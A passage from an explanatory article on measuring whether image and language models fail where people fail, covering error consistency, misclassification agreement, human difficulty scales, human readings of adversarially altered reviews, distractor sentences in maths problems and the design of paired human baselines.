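With the line at 10%, no error counts as a defect anymore, although neither the model nor anyone's answers have changed. Twenty raters are too few to show that a share is below 10%. Even if nobody gives the model's answer, establishing a defect takes at least 11 raters for a line at 25%, 14 at 20%, 19 at 15%, 29 at 10% and 59 at 5%.

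Stock and Cisse used five raters for their own questions, as did Beyer and colleagues, but five are too few for this one. Even 0 of 5 gives an upper limit of 45.1%, which is above 15%, so a tester using this rule could never establish a defect, however badly the model behaved. The tester could still excuse some errors, because 3 of 5 gives a lower limit of 18.9%.

With 20 raters, one stray click can turn a defect into an undecided error. If the same 20 people judge all 160 images and one of them picks at random among ten classes, that person will match the model on about 16 images. Attention checks and spreading the work over more people both help. With 30 raters per image, an error can still count as a defect at the 15% threshold if one rater gives the model's answer.

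The tester can also plan a second round for the 48 undecided errors. Thirty new raters per error would add 1,440 answers to the original 3,200. If the tester judges these errors by the new answers alone, the stray clicks that left some of them undecided no longer count.

When the list of classes is long, the tester also has to decide whether to group similar ones. Suppose people can see that a frosted photograph shows a white dog and guess evenly among ten similar breeds. Each breed gets about 10% of the answers, so the model's breed falls below the 15% line even though people make the same kind of mistake. The tester can avoid this by counting any answer from the same group of breeds, other than the original label, as a match. Peychev and colleagues' groups could be a starting point, but the tester should fix the groups before seeing which errors would count as matches.

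## Comparing patterns of error between people and models

Judging errors one at a time shows which ones are defects, but neither that nor accuracy shows whether the model generally fails where people fail. Suppose a person and a model label the same 100 frosted photographs, and each gets 80 right. They may have missed the same 20 photographs, or 40 different ones between them. In the first case, someone who knows which photographs people find hard can predict where the model will go wrong. In the second, the person correctly labeled every photograph that the model missed.

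### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, proposed a score called error consistency to tell these cases apart. The score uses only whether each answer is right or wrong. Two observers agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong, even if their wrong answers differ.

The share of images on which a person and a model agree is hard to interpret by itself, because two accurate observers often agree just by being right. If each is right on 90% of images and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of images (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) gives this as the reason for using a corrected agreement score to compare models with people.

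The correction starts with the agreement expected from unrelated errors. If the observers' accuracies are p₁ and p₂, then

expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

The numerator is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. A score of 1 means the observers agree on every image, 0 means they agree as often as they would if their errors were unrelated, and a negative score means they agree less often than that. The formula is Cohen's kappa, which social scientists and medical researchers have long used to compare human raters.

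Suppose a person is right on 80 of 100 images and a model on 90. The expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If they actually agree on 80 images, the score is (0.80 − 0.74) ÷ (1 − 0.74), or 0.23. These figures imply that both are right on 75 images, both are wrong on 5, only the person is right on 5, and only the model is right on 15.

The person shares five of the model's ten errors, although the score is 0.23. The table shows how the score changes with the number of shared errors.

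| Model's 10 errors that the person shares | Images on which they agree | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | −0.15 |
| 2 | 74 | 0 |
| 5 | 80 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 90 | 0.62 |

Even if the person fails on every image that the model fails on, the score is only 0.62, because the person also fails on ten images that the model gets right. Error consistency therefore doesn't measure the share of the model's errors that are reasonable. A difference in accuracy limits the score, since observers with accuracies p₁ and p₂ can't agree on more than 1 − |p₁ − p₂| of the images.

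*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) offers a more intuitive way to read the score. Suppose the model copies the person's result (right or wrong) on a share c of the images and is right or wrong independently of the person on the rest. If the two have the same accuracy, they agree on a share c + (1 − c) × expected of the images, and the formula gives a score of exactly c. A score of 0.3 then means that the two behave as if one copied 30% of its results from the other.

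When accuracies differ, another factor affects the score. In the example, a score of 0.23 corresponds to copying about 19% of the person's results, and a score of 0.62 corresponds to copying half of them and being right on all the rest. This factor disappears if people are right on exactly half of the images, so Klein and colleagues recommend using such a set to compare models of different accuracy.

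### The 2020 results

Geirhos and colleagues applied the score to 16 standard convolutional networks, which process an image with small filters that slide across it. The human answers came from earlier experiments. Ten people saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose among 16 categories, such as car, dog and chair. They judged 160 line drawings, 160 black silhouettes and 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. For the combined images, the shape counted as the right answer. A separate experiment with unaltered photographs had only two participants.

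On the images with conflicting shape and texture, the average agreement score between people was 0.331. ResNet-50 scored 0.068 with people, and AlexNet, a much older network, scored 0.080. The developers of CORnet-S, a network with feedback connections, had called it the best current model of object recognition in the primate brain. It scored 0.066 with people but 0.711 with ResNet-50. In all three experiments with altered images, the networks agreed with each other more than people did.

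Networks that did better on ImageNet were more consistent with people on silhouettes, less consistent on unaltered photographs, and no more consistent on the conflicting images or the line drawings. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and these networks very probably recognise objects in different ways.

The networks' low accuracy explains part of these low scores. We can use the paper's accuracy figures to calculate the highest score that ResNet-50 could have reached with a person of average accuracy.

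| Images | People's accuracy | ResNet-50's accuracy | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting shape and texture | 77.5% | 18% | 0.12 |
| Line drawings | 87.2% | 14% | 0.05 |
| Silhouettes | 75.4% | 54% | 0.55 |

On the conflicting images, ResNet-50 scored 0.068, more than half of its possible maximum, so comparing that score with people's 0.331 exaggerates how much their patterns of error differ. The main difference is that the network got most of the images wrong. On line drawings, no network with ResNet-50's accuracy could have scored well. Silhouettes were the only altered images on which the accuracies were close enough for the score to rise much, which may be partly why better networks looked more human there. Klein and colleagues note that, in general, the score is easy to interpret only when the observers have similar accuracies.

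The same problem affects a promising result about training. Geirhos and another group of colleagues had earlier trained networks to rely more on shape. On the conflicting images, the network that relied most on shape scored 0.195 when compared with people, while a standard network scored about 0.07. But the shape-trained network probably also got more of these images right, since the right answer was the shape, and this alone would have raised the highest score it could get.

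A high score wouldn't prove that two observers work in the same way, because similar errors are necessary but not sufficient for similar processing. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of two sorting programs that follow different steps but always produce the same list.

### Whether both give the same wrong answer

Error consistency, like a count of failures, treats all wrong answers alike, whether a model reads the snowy sign as 80 or as 50. *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (Xu, Bikakis and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes a second score, misclassification agreement, which compares the wrong answers themselves. The paper uses the analogy of a multiple-choice exam. If two students miss the same question, the question may have been hard, but if they keep choosing the same wrong options, they may share a misunderstanding.

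The score uses only the images that both observers get wrong. It is the share of these images on which they give the same wrong label, corrected for chance with the same formula as before. Suppose a person and a model both miss the same 100 images and give the following wrong answers.

| Wrong answer | Person | Model | Expected to match by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Cat | 30% | 40% | 12% |
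| Bear | 30% | 10% | 3% |

The expected agreement is 35%. If they give the same wrong label on 61 of the 100 images, the misclassification agreement is (0.61 − 0.35) ÷ (1 − 0.35), or 0.40.

A pair of observers can score high on error consistency and low on misclassification agreement, or the reverse. Xu, Bikakis and colleagues compared pairs of people and models on 14 sets of altered images and found many pairs of the first kind, which failed on the same images but gave different wrong answers. This happened mostly on heavily altered images where both observers did badly. Other pairs showed the reverse, mostly where accuracy was high. They rarely failed on the same image, but when they did, they often gave the same wrong answer.

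Measuring misclassification agreement takes a lot of images because it is calculated only from those that both the person and the model get wrong. In the earlier example, where the person gets 80 of 100 images right and the model gets 90 right, both are wrong on only five. At that rate, a tester who wanted 100 shared errors would need about 2,000 images.

### Images that are too easy or too hard

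Neither score is very informative when people are almost always right. If a person gets every image right, the observed and expected agreement both equal the model's accuracy. The score is then 0 for any model that makes at least one error, and undefined for a perfect model because the formula divides zero by zero.

Near-perfect accuracy also makes the score unstable. If both observers are right on 97% of images, the expected agreement is about 94%, and agreeing on one more image in 100 raises the score by 0.17. The same change raises it by less than 0.03 if both are right on 75%.

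When images are so degraded that people guess, one person's errors are unrelated to another's. With 16 categories, two people who guess are still both right or both wrong on about 88% of images, because each is usually wrong. Correcting for this chance agreement leaves a score near 0. A model's score with such people is also near 0, however well it recognizes the images.

Defects are easiest to establish on images that people read without trouble, within the range of change that they tolerate, but error consistency is least informative on those images. Removing invalid images makes this conflict worse, because most people get the remaining ones right. The tester may therefore need two sets of images, an easy one for finding defects and a harder one for comparing patterns of error.

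### A scale of difficulty based on people

To choose images of suitable difficulty, the tester needs to know how hard each distortion is for people. Xu and colleagues (2026) used human accuracy to build a scale of difficulty. They took the data from model-vs-human, a public benchmark that Geirhos and colleagues released in 2021, in which people sorted distorted images into 16 categories. The scale covers 65 conditions, each of which is one type of distortion at one level, such as a particular strength of blur.

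They first convert each participant's accuracy a to log-odds, ln(a ÷ (1 − a)). On this scale, a fall from 99% to 95% is much larger than a fall from 60% to 56%, which suits accuracies that crowd together near 100%. They then compare the average for a distorted condition with the average for undistorted images:

difficulty score = (average when distorted − average when undistorted) ÷ standard deviation when undistorted

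Suppose people typically get 90% of undistorted images right, which is 2.20 in log-odds, with a standard deviation of 0.3. If they get 70% right under blur, which is 0.85 in log-odds, the score is (0.85 − 2.20) ÷ 0.3 = −4.5. A more negative score means a harder condition. Blur, noise and low contrast can all be compared on this scale.

A statistical method for finding clusters then sorted the conditions into four groups, which the researchers call regimes.

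| Regime | How people do | How alike their errors are |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | About as well as on undistorted images | Few errors to compare |
| Near | Moderately worse | They fail on many of the same images, often with the same wrong answer |
| Far | Much worse, but above chance | They still share some failures, but fewer wrong answers |
| Extreme | At chance | Hardly at all |

Xu and colleagues suggest that mild distortion creates "false leads", which draw several people to the same wrong answer. As the distortion gets stronger, errors depend more on the individual viewer. Agreement broke down in the extreme regime, which contains the 11 conditions where people did no better than guessing, so the researchers left those conditions out of the comparison with models.

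They also tested whether people's mistakes depend more on the type of distortion or on its difficulty. They compared which classes people confused, which is possible even when the images differ. Conditions of similar difficulty produced similar confusions, and difficulty had a much stronger effect than distortion type. Averaging over all strengths of one distortion, as some earlier comparisons did, therefore mixes quite different kinds of error.

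Each condition had only four participants, so both its position on the scale and its measure of human agreement depend on very few people. Four people make six pairs, and each person is in three of them, so one careless participant affects half of the comparisons. The broad division into regimes is more trustworthy than the position of any single condition because it draws on all of them.

### How the ranking of models changes

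Xu and colleagues compared 31 models from three families: convolutional networks; vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate every patch to every other; and vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text.

A model's agreement with people is hard to interpret without knowing how much people agree with each other. The researchers therefore divided each model's agreement with people by the human–human ceiling, the average agreement between pairs of people on the same images. If a model scores 0.2 with people and people score 0.4 with one another, the ratio is 0.5. The ranking averages error consistency and misclassification agreement, using one condition per distortion type in each regime.

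| Regime | Closer to people | Further from people |
|---|---|---|
| Near | Vision-language models and convolutional networks | Vision transformers |
| Far | Vision-language models and vision transformers | Convolutional networks |

(One sentence in the paper's introduction reverses convolutional networks and transformers, but the abstract and the results agree on this order.)

Transformers had the least human pattern of errors in the near regime, even though they were often more accurate there. In the far regime, convolutional networks' error consistency with people fell almost to zero under blur and noise. A tester would therefore have judged convolutional networks more human than transformers if they used only mild distortions, but less human if they used only strong ones.

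No model came close to the ceiling overall, although several approached it on misclassification agreement in the near regime. Some of the same misleading cues apparently caused errors in both these models and people.

The study can't show that network design causes the differences, because the vision-language models also learned from different data, and some of them use a convolutional network to process images. The study leaves open how much training contributes. It also counts EfficientNet, a convolutional network, as one of the nine vision transformers, though one model is unlikely to have changed the ranking. The statistical tests may make the ranking look more certain than it is, because the four versions of ResNet are not really independent evidence about convolutional networks.

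### Newer models and the ceiling

Most of the models in that study date from 2021 or earlier, and newer ones can do better, at least on silhouettes. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, tested 45 models on 80 silhouettes, using the answers of the ten people in the 2020 study. Thirty-four models were more accurate than people. Four of them, all commercial models that can't be downloaded, also matched or exceeded the human–human ceiling. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but its margin of error included the ceiling.

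The other 30 models that were more accurate than people stayed below the ceiling, typically at about 78% of it. A model's accuracy was a poor guide to how closely its errors resembled people's. SigLIP and CLIP, for example, both learned from images paired with text, but SigLIP was more accurate than people and shared little of their pattern of errors, while CLIP was about as accurate as people and nearly reached the ceiling.

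Eighty images is a small sample, and the highest of 45 scores are partly luck. The result is good evidence that models can reach the ceiling, but weaker evidence that these four have. The silhouettes also involve no noise, blur or attack, so to find out whether current models fail like people under distortion, a tester would have to run them on the images that Xu and colleagues used.

A model can score above the human–human ceiling, despite the name. Suppose half of the images are easy, so that each person gets them right 95% of the time, and half are hard, so that each person gets them right 40% of the time. If people's errors are otherwise random, two people score about 0.34 with each other. A model that gets every easy image right and every hard one wrong scores 0.55 with the same people, because it follows the typical person's pattern without the random slips that make individuals differ.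 A score above the ceiling therefore doesn't mean that the model's errors are more humanlike than a person's.

### How many images a stable score needs

For years, researchers reported error consistency without a confidence interval. Klein and colleagues list several such studies, including those by Ollikka and colleagues and Li and colleagues. Klein and colleagues propose calculating the interval by bootstrapping, which means drawing images at random from the test, allowing repeats, until there are as many as in the original test, and then recalculating the score. After thousands of repetitions, the interval is the range containing the middle 95% of the scores.

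With 400 images, the intervals span about 0.2, about as large as the difference between people and models in the 2021 benchmark. The score of 0.23 in the earlier example came from 100 images, so its 95% interval runs from about 0 to 0.46. With 1,000 images and the same proportions, it would run from about 0.16 to 0.30.

Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 images per observer, with accuracy around 75% and no higher than 90%. They also suggest 50% accuracy, which makes the score easier to interpret, but 75% is better for keeping participants motivated. People take about two seconds to label an image, so 1,000 images make for a long but manageable session. Small tests tend to give scores that are too low when accuracy is near 0% or 100%, because some random draws contain no errors or only errors and therefore score 0.

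A reanalysis of the 2021 benchmark, which had 52 models and typically four to six people per distortion, supported its main finding that people were more consistent with each other than the models were with people. The overall order of the models was fairly stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.88 between the original ranking and the resampled ones, but every model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. The data can therefore separate models far apart in the ranking but not those close together.

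The problem was worse for Brain-Score, a leaderboard that ranks models partly by their consistency with people. One model was clearly first, but any of the other models in the top ten could have been second. Klein and colleagues had to estimate these intervals from assumed accuracies, because the leaderboard doesn't store each model's individual answers. If testers publish right-or-wrong results for every image, others can calculate the intervals directly.

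### Error consistency and the number of defects

A model with a higher score can have more defects. Suppose a person gets 800 of 1,000 images right. Model A gets 750 right and misses the same 200 images as the person, plus 50 others. Model B gets 990 right, and its ten errors are all on images the person gets right.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 250 | 10 |
| Errors where the person is right | 50 | 10 |
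| Observed agreement | 95% | 79% |
| Expected agreement | 65% | 79.4% |
| Error consistency | 0.86 | −0.02 |

Model A's pattern of errors is much like the person's, but it makes five times as many errors that could be defects as Model B does. Model B scores about 0 mainly because it succeeds on the 200 images that the person misses, which is not a good reason to reject it. A minimum score for error consistency would therefore be a poor pass mark for a safety test. Model A would score well partly because it shares human weaknesses, and the developers of Model B could raise its score by making it worse on hard images.

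A high score also doesn't show that any particular error is reasonable. Model A's 50 extra errors, like any others, need to be checked against many people's answers to each image. The 200 errors it shares with the person aren't automatically reasonable either, since the person may have answered "wolf" where the model answered "teapot". High misclassification agreement would make such differences less likely across the shared errors as a group, but it wouldn't show whether any single error is reasonable.

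The score is more useful for planning how people should supervise a model. A supervisor who reviews only the 200 images that people find hard will see 200 of Model A's 250 errors and none of Model B's ten.

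## Building human baselines for text and language models

An attack on a photograph can be too faint to see, but the smallest possible edit to a text is a whole character, which anyone comparing the two versions can find. Deleting one word can also reverse the meaning, as when "not worth watching" becomes "worth watching". Wang, Pei and colleagues (2019) warn in *T3* that changing a single word may fool people as well as the model.

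People also differ more in how they interpret text than in how they recognize images. Nearly everyone can recognize a dog in a clear photograph, but people who read English as a second language may miss a shift in tone that a native speaker notices. Testers therefore have to find out how readers interpret the altered text before counting the model's output as an error.

### What readers make of altered reviews

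In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) tested 378 adults on reviews altered by nine word-replacement attacks. All nine attacks had fooled models that classify film and service reviews as positive or negative. Each participant labelled five altered and five unaltered reviews, none longer than 50 words, without knowing which were which.

People gave the original label to 88.78% of the unaltered reviews but only 71.86% of the altered ones. The attacks differed widely.

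| Reviews | Share that people gave the original label |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 88.78% |
| IGA, Kuleshov, TextFooler and FGA | 84.2% to 87.5% (no significant difference from unaltered) |
| PWWS, BERTAttack and PSO | 63.5% to 74.8% |
| BAE and CLARE | 55.4% each |

Guessing between two labels would give 50% accuracy, so readers of the BAE and CLARE texts did little better than chance. A model's error on such a text is weak evidence of a defect.

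Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that people would put 28.14% of the altered reviews in a different class from the original. But people also mislabelled 11.22% of the unaltered reviews, so the attacks can explain only about 17 of those 28 percentage points. Even 17 may be too high, because the unaltered reviews in the survey were not the ones the attacks had started from, and an attack may succeed more easily on a review that was already unclear.

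The drop also has two possible causes that call for different treatment. If the edits reversed the meaning of some reviews and left the rest just as readable, about 22% of the reviews must have changed class. If the edits made some reviews so confusing that people guessed, about 44% must have become unreadable. Participants rated the altered reviews as less clear (2.60 against 3.44 on a four-point scale), which suggests that confusion played some part. As with altered images, the tester should offer a "can't tell" option to separate these cases.

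Limiting the number of changed words wouldn't solve the problem, because Dyrmishi and colleagues found no correlation between that number and whether people still gave the original label. Software is also a poor substitute for human readers. A grammar checker found errors in 17.7% of the altered reviews, while people reported that the attacks had introduced errors in 40.6%.

Participants' level of English didn't affect how they labelled the reviews, but it did affect whether they noticed the edits. The participants included 59 people with limited working English, 183 with professional English and 136 native or bilingual speakers. Short reviews are easy to read, so the labelling result may not hold for harder texts such as contracts or medical notes.

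### When people write the attacks

Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, tested whether people could fool a model without changing a text's meaning, which would suggest that attack programs simply choose words badly. They asked 43 online workers to replace words in film reviews until a classifier's output changed. The workers saw the output after each edit and had to keep the review natural and its meaning intact.

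Workers edited 170 reviews to try to fool a classifier and succeeded with 48.8% of them. Other people then rated how positive or negative each edited review was. Only 58% of the successful attacks kept the original sentiment, compared with 90% of the failed ones. Many of the successes therefore came from changing what the review meant, which the instructions prohibited.

Mozes and colleagues ran four attack programs on the same reviews. Multiplying each success rate by the share of successes that kept the review's original sentiment gives an estimate of how often each attack really worked.

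| Attack | Reported success | Successes that kept their sentiment | Valid success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 48.8% | 58% | 28% |
| Genetic | 38.2% | 86% | 33% |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 35% |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 82% |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 92% |

The correction cuts the human writers' success rate by almost half but barely changes TextFooler's. It also changes the ranking, since the human writers outperform BAE and the genetic attack only before readers check the results. These estimates are slightly high because Mozes and colleagues left out texts that raters placed exactly in the middle of the scale.

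BAE looks much better here than in the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, where people gave the original label to only 55.4% of its texts. Mozes and colleagues averaged the ratings of three or four people per review, which hides individual misreadings. Their reviews were probably also longer, so one odd word had less effect on the rating. In one review, TextFooler changed "one of the dullest movies" to "one of the neatest movies" and the classifier switched to "positive". Raters still called the review very negative, presumably because the rest of it was clearly negative. A validity rate measured on one collection of texts may therefore be wrong for another, even with the same attack.

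### Altered questions for language models

Robustness tests of language models usually alter a question and check whether the model still finds the answer. In a well-known example, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned a set of 100 grade-school maths problems into templates and generated 50 versions of the set, with new names and numbers. Changing the names affected the models' scores less than changing the numbers. Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores across the 50 versions differed by more than 12 percentage points.

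Mirzadeh and colleagues write that such variation "would not be expected from a grade-school student with genuine mathematical understanding". But they didn't test any students, and anyone who makes occasional slips will score differently on different sets. If a student had a 90% chance of solving each problem, we would expect a gap of about 13 points between the best and worst of 50 sets of 100 problems. The gap would be smaller if the student always solved some problems and always failed others. We would need to test students to know whether the models varied more than people do.

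Another of their tests added a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Clauses like this lowered the scores of every model tested, by over 65% in the worst case.

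These models date from 2024. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) had already found that irrelevant text caused large drops in performance on an earlier set of problems. According to *SMART* (2025), noise in maths questions still reduced the reasoning scores of some newer models, by 26.75% for GPT-4.1 and 8.37% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

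### The sentence about cats

In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) looked for sentences that would mislead a model when added to any maths problem. One was "Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives". Another was advice to save 20% of earnings, and a third was a question about whether the answer could be around 175.

A program repeatedly altered problems until DeepSeek V3, a relatively cheap model, got them wrong. The researchers then gave these altered problems to DeepSeek R1, a stronger model that works through problems step by step, and it appeared to answer 114 of them incorrectly. People who checked these failures found that only about 60% of the altered problems still meant the same as the originals, and that R1's answer was wrong in about 80% of those. So only about 55 of the 114 apparent failures (0.6 × 0.8 × 114) were errors on valid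 inputs.

In the final test, on 225 other problems, R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%, or from roughly three problems to ten. The higher figure counts a problem as failed if any of the three added sentences led to a wrong answer. Three chances to fail will produce more failures than one, even if the sentences have no effect. If the results table lists the sentences in the order the paper introduces them, the one about cats left R1's error rate unchanged, although according to the abstract it more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer.

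Rajeev and colleagues state, as a premise and not a finding, that people ignore such sentences when solving a problem. This is easy to believe of the sentence about cats, but less obvious for "Could the answer possibly be around 175?", which might well influence someone who is unsure.

Other tests of irrelevant text share this gap. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) involved no human participants. For *Adaptive Distraction* (2025), five students compared 800 original questions with altered versions and judged that 91% to 99% of the altered questions kept the same answer, depending on the dataset. This is a useful check of validity, but the students didn't solve the questions, so it doesn't show how often the added text would have misled them.

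A non-exhaustive search found no studies that gave people the same altered maths problems as the models. Without such a study, "people would not make this error" is an assumption. Education researchers have good reason to doubt it, since they have long studied how irrelevant information affects pupils. *Iterative LLM-Based Generation and Refinement of Distracting Conditions in Math Word Problems* (2025) cites several of their studies.

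### Rewording and misspelling

Changes that add no information can also alter a model's answers. *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) reports that random wording changes lowered accuracy in all seven models tested, by 6.87% for GPT-5-nano and 35.68% for the much smaller Gemma-2-2B. *perturber* (2026), which describes a tool for rewording questions and adding typing errors, notes that a paraphrase sometimes improves accuracy. A tester should count changes in both directions, because gains and losses can cancel out in an average.

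Some tests require a model to succeed on every version of a request. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compares ordinary accuracy with a score that gives credit only if the model handles ten closely related versions. For instructions about the number of words, GPT-5 fell from 96.0% to 88.0% and Qwen3-32B from 83.1% to 40.0%. A person who gets each version right 96% of the time, and whose errors are independent, would handle all ten only 66% of the time (0.96¹⁰), so GPT-5 was much more consistent than that person would be. Researchers need to score human participants by the same rule before concluding that a drop like this is unhuman.

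Some evidence suggests that models are more sensitive to wording when classifying texts that people are also uncertain about. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) used 64 versions of the instructions for sorting texts into categories. The models' answers often varied more on texts that human coders had disagreed about, although this pattern was stronger in some models than in others. The human coders didn't receive the 64 versions, so the result can't show how much rewording would have changed their answers.

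### People who answered the same altered questions

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave people and models the same altered questions, about everyday situations rather than maths. Their main experiment compared 142 online participants with 46 models. Each participant read 55 short scenarios and chose the more likely of two endings.

People chose the correct ending only 71% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%. Small changes that should have made no difference affected people a lot:

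- When coffee is on the table and Ali turns on the stove, 79% of people said that the coffee gets colder.
- When the scenario mentions stew instead of coffee, fewer than 1% said that the stew gets colder.

Swapping "coffee" for "stew" strongly affected people's accuracy, and many models made mistakes similar to people's. Across the types of scenario, the scores of one of these models, gemma-4-12b, had a correlation of 0.89 with people's accuracy.

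Carelessness doesn't explain all of the human errors. In a repeat of the experiment, participants later saw the questions they had got wrong again, and they tended to make the same mistakes and even justify them. (The paper gives the size of this group as 70 in one place and 49 in another.)

But the stew answer may not be an error. In ordinary conversation, people mention a stove because it matters to the story, so readers may assume that the stew is about to be heated. The stew question would fail the rule suggested for images, which counts an input as valid only if at least 70% of people give the original label.

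That rule doesn't work for every kind of text. The sentiment of a review depends largely on how readers take it, so if most readers find an altered review positive, its label has changed. But in the arithmetic problem, Oliver would still have 190 kiwis even if most people subtracted the small ones. For questions with a provable answer, the tester should have a few careful people work through each altered version without a time limit and confirm that the answer is still correct and the wording is clear. Ordinary participants' accuracy is a separate measurement, and their mistakes are no reason to remove a question.

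*Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023) compares people and models on misleading instructions. It likewise recommends measuring what people do instead of assuming it, because their behaviour is often hard to predict.

### A paired design

To measure how an edit affects people, the tester needs different people to answer the original and altered versions of each question. Anyone who has already solved the kiwi problem will remember the answer or spot the extra clause. The simplest solution is to split participants at random into two groups. One group gets the original versions of half the questions and the altered versions of the rest, and the other group gets the reverse. Both groups then see an equal mix of original and altered questions, and every altered question can be compared with its own original.

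The model and the participants need the same instructions. Shi and colleagues found that telling a model to ignore irrelevant information reduced its errors, so a tester who gives the model that advice has to give it to the participants too. If a test changes the order of the answer options, participants should also see the changed order.

Time and tools are harder to match. A reasoning model can write pages of working before it answers, so people need paper and enough time to check their work. If the model can run code, people should at least have a calculator. They shouldn't use a chatbot, but that is difficult to prevent online. Studdiford and Lupyan collected their main data in January 2025, before AI agents that can fill in surveys became common, but still checked whether some participants' answers looked suspiciously like a model's, and found no sign of it. For a new study, supervised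 sessions would be safer.

The tester can then compare how much the edits reduce each side's accuracy:

excess drop = (model on originals − model on altered) − (people on originals − people on altered)

In an invented example with 100 pairs of questions:

| | Originals | Altered | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 74% | 6 points |
| Model | 95% | 85% | 10 points |

The model is more accurate than people on both versions, so it passes if the standard is the average person's performance. But the edits affect it more. Its error rate triples from 5% to 15%, while people's rises from 20% to 26%, so its excess drop in accuracy is 4 points. It appears to fail if the standard is that a change should affect the model no more than it affects people.

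A hundred pairs are too few to be sure that the model's drop is larger than people's. Suppose the model misses 12 questions that it had answered correctly and correctly answers 2 that it had missed. Its 10-point drop then has a margin of error of about 7 points either way. With 20 people answering each version, the margin on people's drop is at least 2.6 points, so the 4-point excess could easily be due to chance. More participants would hardly help, because most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of questions. With about 400 pairs, a 4-point excess would be just large enough to distinguish from chance. That takes 16,000 answers, or 400 people answering 40 questions each. At a minute and a half per question and $15 an hour, paying the participants would cost about $6,000.

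The same answers also help judge individual errors. When people write their own answers, two of them rarely give the same wrong number by chance, so if six of 20 people also answer 185 to the kiwi problem, the model was probably misled by something that also misleads people. If all 20 answer 190, the error looks like a defect in the model.

### Whether models fail where people expect

A user reading a model's answer has only a sense of which questions are hard, not a human baseline. In the maths experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, that sense was a poor guide to where ChatGPT 3.5 would fail. Results from Studdiford and Lupyan suggest it is more useful for some tasks and models. Someone who expected gemma-4-12b to fail on the types of scenario that people find hard would often have been right.

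However, the most accurate models in that study matched people's pattern of errors less closely, because they avoided mistakes that people often make. The errors that remain may be harder to anticipate. Studdiford and Lupyan didn't ask anyone to predict the models' answers, so their study shows where people and models fail, but not where users expect models to fail.

A tester can measure those beliefs by showing the questions to a separate group and asking which ones the model will get wrong. The questions should ideally include both original and altered versions, with each person seeing only one version of any question. Suppose the model fails on 10% of the questions that people expect it to solve and 10% of those they expect it to fail. Their expectations then don't help predict its errors, and a user who double-checks only the answers to hard-looking questions will catch no more errors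 than one who checks the same number at random. If the rates are 2% and 30%, checking the answers to hard-looking questions is a sensible use of time.

This test is particularly useful for altered questions. People may not expect a stray remark about small kiwis to matter, and would then trust the model's answer to the altered problem as much as its answer to the original.
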